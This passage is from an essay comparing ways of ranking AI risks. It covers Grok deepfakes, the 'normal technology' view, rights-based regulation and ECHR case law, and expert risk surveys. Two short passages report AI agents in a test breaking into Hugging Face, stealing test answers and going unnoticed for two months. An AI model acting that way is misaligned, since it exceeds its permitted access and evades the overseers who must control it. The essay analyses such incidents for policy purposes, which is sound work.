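People could use Grok to digitally undress a woman who had never used Grok or X herself. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Of those, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others were included because a page showed their portrait next to a link to a nudifier, or because of old search results alone.

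Members of parliament in Europe have staff and lawyers, but they still have to find and report the images themselves. A schoolgirl with no lawyer has much less chance of getting an image removed. EU law sets no deadline for removal, while British and American rules give platforms 48 hours.

Catastrophists can also use this reason, because a farmer who has never touched a computer has no say in whether a company in San Francisco builds a dangerous system. Sexual deepfakes mostly hurt women, while extinction would kill everyone, so the argument favours present harms only if a government cares about how harm is distributed as well as how much there is.

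### Different reasons for the same priority

The groups that want governments to concentrate on present harms disagree about distant ones. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group with a focus on European rights and democracy, says it takes long-term risks seriously. It rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), sets out its objections.

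One objection is that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and ask only how to make it safe. This is a reasonable criticism of many company heads. It does not apply to campaigners who want to ban AGI, and applies only partly to Amodei, who wants to slow it down.

Loi and colleagues also criticise calculations that count all future generations, because these let even a 1% chance of extinction outweigh violations of the rights of people alive today. The 1% is also usually an opinion collected in a survey, unlike the odds of a coin toss. The objection about future generations is a good one, but it does not apply to catastrophists who count only people alive today, whereas the objection about opinions applies to both groups.

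The paper's most interesting argument is that damage to rights could itself lead to catastrophe. Loi and colleagues argue that rights violations weaken democracy, that weak democracies fail to cooperate, and that countries cannot deal with existential threats without cooperation. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They offer no evidence for the comparison, but if they are right, people who put catastrophic risks first also have reason to care about biased algorithms and election misinformation.

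DAIR puts more weight on who profits from AI, as its reply to the 2023 pause letter showed. AlgorithmWatch shares that concern, but it takes distant risks more seriously and would use forecasting methods from other fields, as long as they do not displace attention to justice and autonomy.

*Are AI existential risks real*, a July 2025 commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argued that governments and researchers with limited resources should spend most of their time on problems more urgent than misaligned AI, because AGI seemed remote. Its evidence included signs that progress had slowed and a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. The commentary still accepted that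 misaligned AI could be extremely dangerous and that people would eventually have to deal with it.

That last claim looks much weaker now that AI helps to build its own successors. AI agents still have limits: in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their August 2026 essay, which argues from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But Brookings' advice depended on there being "plenty of time", so someone who accepted it in 2025 should now want more work on loss of control, though deepfakes and wrongful arrests are no less urgent than they were.

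### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology. They mean that it could change the world as electricity did, but that people would remain in control, and they reject the idea of AI as a new species that might take over. They argue that its effects on jobs will come slowly, because companies first have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) do not fit entirely within the near-term camp, because they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they have moved from writing about present harms to writing about the medium term. Their main worries include mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, a declining free press and surveillance. They argue that these matter far more than a machine takeover if AI is a normal technology.

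Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements could settle the question. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because further observation will not reveal whether a war is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research on misalignment, but not to restrict people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that have no solid foundation.

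Their main policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences and bans on downloadable models. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft whoever wrote the message. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI.

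Besides ways to deal with harm after it happens, Narayanan and Kapoor propose early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They think people who fear superintelligence should support these three measures too. They admit that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging competition through open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

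The writer Derek Thompson accepts their view of jobs but not of safety. He thinks AI's unpredictable abilities in hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are well known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction would therefore work for a few months at most, and governments would need ever harsher measures to maintain it. The reply also notes that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption made online banking possible after courts and officials rolled those rules back.

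In the same essay, they concede that the slow spread of AI offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise before using it. They also concede that governments have invested far too little in resilience; a better policy does not make a hospital safer if its software stays out of date.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with some of their natural allies about regulation. Rights groups generally like the EU AI Act's treatment of whole fields, such as hiring, as high-risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can be a mistake, because the same field includes both life-changing decisions and harmless tasks such as reading scanned text. Their caution about restrictions is not an argument against the nudifier ban, though. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against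 existing harms such as deepfakes.

### When the past is a poor guide

Catastrophists reply that a record of past harm is of little use when AI's abilities change from year to year. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not.

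Grok is a useful test of this reply. Fake pornography was already circulating before 2025, and one of the largest forums for it held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Anyone who studied that record could have predicted how people would abuse an image editor inside a social network, and X could have put this in a risk report. But they could not have predicted from the record that people would make millions of images in nine days. Records of past harm also don't help predict kinds of harm that have no precedent.

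### When the first case could be a disaster

Catastrophists also repeat that a first failure may be too large to learn from. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on preparing for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, adds that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern such AI, so society cannot wait until it exists to start.

People who put present harms first can answer that once a type of harm has been documented, governments have enough reason to prevent the next case and need not wait for another victim. Shultz and colleagues object that EU rules act only after the damage, and want regulators to step in earlier. Resilience also works in advance, including against dangers nobody has identified.

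Supporters of the near-term harm approach can also say that institutions learn by doing, so a country with no regulator to deal with nudifier websites is badly placed to deal with anything worse. This is partly true, but an official who knows how to get a website taken down does not necessarily know how to inspect a model inside a laboratory. Some preparation for catastrophe has to be specific to it, and the approach gives a government no strong reason to fund that part.

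### When the hypothetical happens

Some events that critics could fairly call hypothetical in 2023 have now happened. The Hugging Face break-in is a particular problem for "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system which misread its instructions would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagined a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, but OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for two months.

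A defender could say that the rest of the incident went much as the theory predicts. The agents were in a test, and OpenAI promised tighter controls once it found out. Stronger security at the companies they attacked, a form of resilience, might also have stopped them. This argument is good enough for a theft of test answers, but it would not be if agents could do something irreversible in the two months before anyone noticed.

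## The case for starting from fundamental rights

Catastrophists and supporters of the near-term approach both count harms, though they disagree about which ones. The fundamental-rights approach starts from the question of what a state or a company may do to a person at all. On this view, a right limits what anyone may do to one person for the gain of many. If the police could prevent twenty burglaries by secretly reading one innocent family's messages, a tally of harms might justify it, but the family could still object that the police had no right to trade away its privacy.

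A government that starts from rights will sometimes act where one that starts from documented harms would not. Suppose cameras in a city square recognise every passing face, never make a mistake and have never led to a wrongful arrest. A government looking for documented victims would find nothing to fix. But the digital rights group Access Now considers remote biometric identification incompatible with human rights, not merely a risk to them, and in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* it asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Conversely, a translator who loses work to AI is harmed, but usually nobody has breached a right.

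Few rights are absolute. European states may never torture anyone, whatever the benefit, but they may limit privacy, property and free expression for a good enough reason. Courts test those limits by asking a set of questions in a fixed order.

### Five questions about the Dutch benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance. For years the tax office looked for fraud in these claims, partly with a self-learning algorithm that built risk profiles and singled out applicants with a second nationality, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022). Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to pay back the whole allowance. No court applied the test to the entire affair, but the Dutch data protection authority and the judges together answered most of the test's questions.

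1. Did the state interfere with a right? It did, by storing people's data and treating them differently because of a second passport. In May 2018 its system still listed more than 1.4 million people as dual nationals, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported. Storing the data was an interference even for those who never lost a cent.
2. Did a law allow it? The authority found no sufficient legal basis, according to the fines database Enforcement Tracker, and said the tax office should have deleted the data in January 2014. A court could stop here and find a breach, without asking how much fraud the software caught.
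3. Did the state have a legitimate aim? Yes, because preventing fraud is one. Governments seldom lose at this step.
4. Was the interference necessary? The authority found that officials did not need the second nationality to assess a claim, or even to fight organised fraud.
5. Was the burden on each person proportionate to the gain? For years the judges did not properly ask. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, began to apply proportionality to the repayments only in 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021).

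Suppose the software had recovered more money from real fraudsters than it cost innocent parents. It might then have passed a cost-benefit test, but the state would still have failed the second and fourth questions. Rights can be weighed, since the fifth question compares gains with burdens, but the court does this last, and the state has to justify what it did to this particular family.

The scandal is weaker evidence that the approach protects people. Thousands of families suffered severe financial and psychological problems before the courts changed course, and the government resigned only in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over the nationality data. In 2022 it added €3.7 million, less than €14 per person, for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, not all of them childcare claimants. "For over 6 years, people were often wrongly labeled as fraudsters,"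 its chairman said in AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

The Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional lawyers, how the safeguards could have failed. In its *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the commission called the failings "serious and systemic" and found that they involved all branches of government, though it thought the rule of law had worked in the end. The constitutional lawyer Eva van Vugt points out that the Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether Acts of Parliament comply with it. Judges may still test those Acts against human rights treaties, but they were slow to do so.

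### Rights or risks

While the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, Access Now objected to the plan to grade AI systems by risk. It argued that companies can sensibly grade risks to their own business, but the Commission wanted them to grade risks to other people's rights. This would treat those rights as quantities to weigh against profit, and the companies doing the grading would benefit from a low score. Access Now preferred the model of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. European data protection authorities had said that people keep their rights under that law no matter how low the risk is.

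Access Now also feared that regulators would miss dangerous systems wrongly graded as low-risk. It gave the example of software that guesses a person's gender from their face, which many people consider trivial but which systematically misgenders trans people. The group proposed requiring anyone who wants to use an AI system, in any field, to show first that it does not violate human rights. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, an academic journal article by Leufer, makes a similar case, but Leufer works for Access Now, so the article adds little independent support.

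The finished Act partly supports the fear that systems will be graded wrongly. It lists sensitive uses, such as assessing asylum claims, but a listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows why this test is hard to apply. The risk must come from the software itself, not only from the official's final decision, yet the Act sets no standard for proving the link. An interference with privacy may also be proportionate and therefore lawful, so whoever grades the system has to assess proportionality, as a judge would, before the rules apply. The Dutch software would probably not have escaped, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

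Defenders of grading reply that regulators have to decide where to look first. An inspector cannot examine every spam filter as closely as software that cuts off benefits, and a company with a harmless product should not have to fill in the same forms as one with a risky product. This is a strong reply to the demand for a full assessment of everything, but it does not answer the argument for bans, because a regulator that has banned a practice no longer has to decide how risky each instance is.

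The two sides disagree less in practice than in their slogans. Access Now accepted that risk assessment could play a role once a human rights assessment had been done, and wrote elsewhere that the reason to identify risks is to protect rights better. The two sides still disagree about who grades the system and whether some uses should be ruled out beforehand. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, deny that EU rules on AI are fundamentally rights-driven. They attribute the rules to Europe's particular culture, politics and history, and see no reason for other countries that care about rights to copy them.

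### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with measures that fit the severity and probability of the harm. Early drafts contained levels of risk, including one that would have led to bans. The negotiators soon removed these levels, and Stoyanova cannot say why because the talks were confidential. She doubts that the change made the treaty weaker than the EU's AI Act, because the treaty's general duties apply to every AI system it covers, whether or not the system is high-risk. However, those duties are vague enough for a reluctant government to meet with little effort.

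The treaty binds states, and each state chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to achieve less because it exempts most private activity. The treaty also leaves out national security.

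The Council of Europe's AI treaty was still not in force in September 2026, two years after it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty therefore needs at least four more, including three from member states, since the EU is not one. Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls it "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal.

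### How HUDERIA ranks risks to rights

The same organisation has published a method for assessing AI systems, known as HUDERIA, which governments and companies may use or ignore. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sets out four parts. A team studies the system and its setting, consults the people it may affect, assesses the harm in detail and then plans what to do about it. For each possible harm the team considers four things:

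- Scale is how serious the harm would be, especially for the people least able to bear it.
- Scope is how many people it would reach, and for how long.
- Reversibility is how far anyone could restore those people to their earlier situation.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. In the Dutch case, the scale was high for a family that lost its savings, and the scope ran to thousands of families. Reversibility was poor because the state can return money but not the years a family spent in debt. The method ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring the victims, and finally compensating them.

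After a first rating of the harms on these four variables, the team asks whether the use is incompatible with human rights, in which case it should drop the system. It also asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks, a kind of weighing that Access Now distrusts. The method has no formula for combining the four variables. Assessors are told to consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but they decide how.

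HUDERIA does not give present harms priority just because they are present. An AI-made pandemic would rank near the top on scale, scope and irreversibility, so the argument would be about its probability, as it is between catastrophists and their critics. But the method is for helping a team judge one system. A minister choosing which of twenty problems to address in a single bill could borrow its four variables, but would still have to decide how to weight them.

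### Impact assessments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act includes a narrower, compulsory version of this method, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, certain organisations must complete one before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the regulator but don't need its permission to go ahead.

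The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some users of AI in credit scoring and in life and health insurance. A private employer that buys hiring software is normally exempt. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this leaves out the vast majority of organisations. It adds that the makers of high-risk systems need only manage risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. They may be unable to reduce bias that comes from an underlying general-purpose model. Rights groups were in a related dispute over whether the EU's code of practice should require model makers to assess such risks.

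An honest assessment might have helped Dutch parents, because officials would have had to name dual nationals as a group at risk and provide a way to complain. But a tax office convinced it was catching fraudsters could have filled in the form and carried on, so the assessment needs a regulator or court willing to review it.

### When rights conflict, or all need attention at once

Rights can conflict. Grok users could make sexual images of real people in private, and a regulator that wanted to catch them all would have to inspect millions of private chats. This would serve the right to protection of the women pictured but intrude on other users' right to privacy. Courts deal with such conflicts by asking the same questions about necessity and proportionality, and might accept a filter inside the image generator but reject a search of everyone's messages. Rights are still useful when they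 conflict, but their supporters end up weighing competing interests after all, and nobody may know the answer until a court rules.

The objection that rights do not set priorities is harder to answer. The law forbids both a discriminatory benefits system and an unlawful camera, but it does not specify which one an agency with a few dozen inspectors should investigate first. The Dutch authority fined the tax office in 2021 for keeping data that it should have deleted in 2014, and the law alone would not have led it to investigate sooner. Regulators could partly rank cases by starting with those that involve absolute rights, irreversible breaches or victims who cannot defend themselves. These criteria would not rank two breaches of the same kind, and most supporters of the rights-based approach would then also count the people affected by each.

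Critics also say that a right needs an identifiable victim. Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must normally claim to be victims of a breach. But this rule limits who may sue and does not limit the state's duties. The Dutch authority imposed its fines as a regulator, without having to wait for a parent to win a lawsuit. HUDERIA also covers people whom a system may affect in future. The objection is stronger for people who do not yet exist, since it is unclear whether they have rights now.

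### The right to life and foreseeable disasters

Most of the rights discussed so far restrain the state, but some also oblige it to act. Stoyanova reads the AI convention as placing such positive obligations on governments, including a duty to prevent companies from doing harm. The important obligation for catastrophic risk comes from Article 2 of the older European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held for decades that a state can breach this article by failing to prevent a death.

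*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and shot his father dead. The judges said the police must take reasonable steps to protect an identified person when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. The judges found no breach because the police had not had enough warning.

Later judgments do not require a threat to a named person. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had killed 39 people in a neighbouring slum, two years after experts warned of that danger. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities through licensing, supervision and practical safety measures. In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), on the Beslan school siege, which killed more than 330 people, it found that the authorities had done too little despite fairly specific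 warnings of an attack in the area.

*Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) relaxed the demand for proof. Criminals had dumped and burned waste for decades in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. The applicants could not prove that the pollution had caused their own illnesses, but the court found a breach of the right to life. It held that the state had to protect people against a serious danger it knew about, even if the effect on a particular person was scientifically uncertain.

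Together these cases cover much of the misuse pathway. If a government learns that a model gives real help to people trying to make a pathogen, it knows of a danger to life and does not need to know who would die. *Öneryıldız* suggests that it should have inspection and safety rules in place before it learns this, as it would for an explosives factory. This argument extends the case law and is not a settled rule, and Stoyanova notes that human rights standards on AI are not yet precise.

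Loss of control fits less well. In the cases the applicants won, the authorities had an expert report, intelligence about an attack, or years of visible pollution. After the break-in at Hugging Face, no government can claim to be unaware of AI agents escaping from a test. That awareness is a fair basis for a duty to investigate and supervise, but it does not establish a real risk that such agents will kill everyone. A catastrophist who relies on a 1% chance of extinction would be asking the court to go well beyond these judgments.

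The closest precedent for a global and gradual danger is *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), in which an association of older women complained about Swiss climate policy. The court found that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life by failing to adopt adequate climate rules. It let the association sue, partly because climate change burdens future generations, but rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. It did not decide the case under the right to life. The judges relied on a scientific consensus on climate change that is much firmer than any about extinction from AI.

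Even a clear duty would not settle which risks come first. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the court found a breach of the right to life because the authorities had ignored warnings before a deadly mudslide. But it repeated that it would not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state, and would take account of the choices that governments must make about "priorities and resources". The right to life therefore sets a minimum. A European government that did nothing about a well-documented danger from AI could lose in court, but one that spent modestly on it and more on discrimination probably would not.

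The minimum is also mostly European, whereas many leading AI companies are American. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the American constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. The case concerned a boy whose father had beaten him after social workers received repeated warnings. Europeans also cannot easily sue each other's governments in the Strasbourg court. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court rejected a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against dozens of countries, holding that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them.

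Rights would also limit how a government responds to a catastrophic risk. A state that suspended a laboratory's work or searched users' chats in the name of the right to life would have to answer the same five questions as the Dutch tax office. It would need a law that allowed the measure and evidence that nothing milder would work.

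## Estimating how likely and how severe each risk is

A government that wants to suspend a laboratory's work or decide where to send its inspectors needs some idea of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It can try to count harms that already happen, such as wrongful arrests. For harms that have never happened, it has to ask people what they expect, and surveys of experts have given such different answers that every camp can cite one that supports its view.

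### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw how the panel's answers were spread and read the reasons people had given, without knowing who had written them, so nobody's reputation gave their opinion extra weight.

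The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts most of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into seven groups:

- Discrimination and toxicity: unfair discrimination, toxic content, and systems that work worse for some groups
- Privacy and security: loss of privacy, and security weaknesses in AI systems
- Misinformation: false information, and the loss of a shared reality
- Malicious use: disinformation and surveillance at scale, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud
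- Human–computer interaction: overreliance on AI, and loss of human agency
- Society and the environment: power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, devaluation of human effort, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and environmental harm
- Failures of AI systems: goals that conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, the welfare of AI systems themselves, and risks from AI agents interacting

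Some of these categories are causes of harm rather than harms. A race between companies doesn't hurt anyone by itself but makes disasters more likely, so a score for "competitive dynamics" partly counts damage that also belongs in other categories. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, because an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to what they expected by September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

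| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
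| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An event can count as a catastrophe without killing anyone, and the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would qualify on its financial damage alone.

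### The five highest scores

The experts first assumed business as usual, meaning that governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI. On that assumption the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
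|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

These risks include concerns from every camp. Catastrophists worry most about weapons and dangerous capabilities, false information already harms people, and both AlgorithmWatch and Amodei fear concentrated power. First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points, which is too little to justify putting one of these risks before another. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap.

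An average score can also obscure the worst outcomes. An expert who divides the points equally between "substantial" and "severe" gives a score of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. Another expert might reach the same score by giving 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 35 to substantial, 10 to minor and 5 to negligible. Each level adds one point to the score, but the financial losses grow roughly a hundredfold, so the score does not measure expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A government that cares most about the largest disasters should look at the chance of catastrophe.

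All 272 experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, and they spread their choices widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Some experts may have been thinking of harms that the severity scale measures badly, or of risks outside their own field that had been in the news.

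### What the experts thought mitigation could do

The experts then assumed that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics. It fell by eight points, to 9%, for AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

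If the panel is right, fairly ordinary policies could nearly halve the danger from the most alarming capabilities. But the team deliberately described these policies only briefly, so one expert may have imagined safety tests and another an international treaty. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to fall. The team did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and a government needs to know both to choose between them.

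Environmental harm seems out of place beside weapons. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. In a group that small, a few pessimists can easily shift the average.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel rated AI users and people affected by others' use of AI as the most vulnerable, giving them median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got a 2. For responsibility, the makers of general-purpose models got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got 4 or 5 for most. Affected people got 2 or 3.

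This fits the catastrophists' complaint that AI companies do not bear the full cost of a disaster, but it applies to discrimination as well. It is also normal in other industries such as aviation, where passengers suffer most in a crash but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues point out that compulsory standards, enforcement and liability help to close this gap in other industries, but are new or missing for AI.

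One panel expert who disagreed compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who deserves blame.

The panel judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed overall of 14 sectors. Health care also scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

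### What a 21.5% chance means here

The percentages are averages of the panel's beliefs, not frequencies. The experts specialized in AI risk but had no verifiable record of accurate forecasts.

The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. The team sought experts who work on identifying or reducing harm from AI, and accepted self-nominations. These experts may worry more than others, as Saeri and colleagues accept, and may worry most about the risks they specialise in. The panel's range of perspectives was also narrow, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

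Different types of harm at the same level of the scale may not be equally severe. A million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and a permanent global dictatorship all count as catastrophic, though the team thinks the dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two experts who both answer 15% may be thinking of very different events, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will kill a million people by 2030.

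Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the separate risk estimates into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they never asked for a joint probability and the disasters are probably correlated. One AI-assisted attack on power grids, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses at once. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes instead overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would equal that of the most likely risk, a little over 20%.

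MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The frameworks cited in the study include American rules for dams. But engineers can study past dam failures, and no comparable record exists for most of these risks. The study gives good reason to investigate all 24 risks and prepare for several of them, though it is a poor basis for a rule that takes effect at exactly 10%.

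### Lower numbers from forecasting tournaments

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Forecasting tournament estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest of these is about one-sixtieth of the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

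Much of the difference comes from how each study defined catastrophe. The tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's required one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. The estimates also depend on who answers, since specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters may exaggerate less, but their success on ordinary questions does not guarantee that they can predict an unprecedented event. The tournament's forecasts are also too old to reflect what AI systems can do now.

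### Surveys of AI researchers

Many people in AI use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that no scientific method can determine the odds.

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked published AI researchers to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2023 it asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents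 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half put the risk at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. One version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023, so researchers had not necessarily become more worried.

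Another survey from 2024 seems to show the opposite. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers. They asked an open-ended question about what "one thing" most worried people about AI. Only 3.4% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. The team called the result a "corrective" to the focus on speculative, long-term risks.

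### Why the two surveys give such different pictures

The two results are compatible, because a researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half of respondents also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

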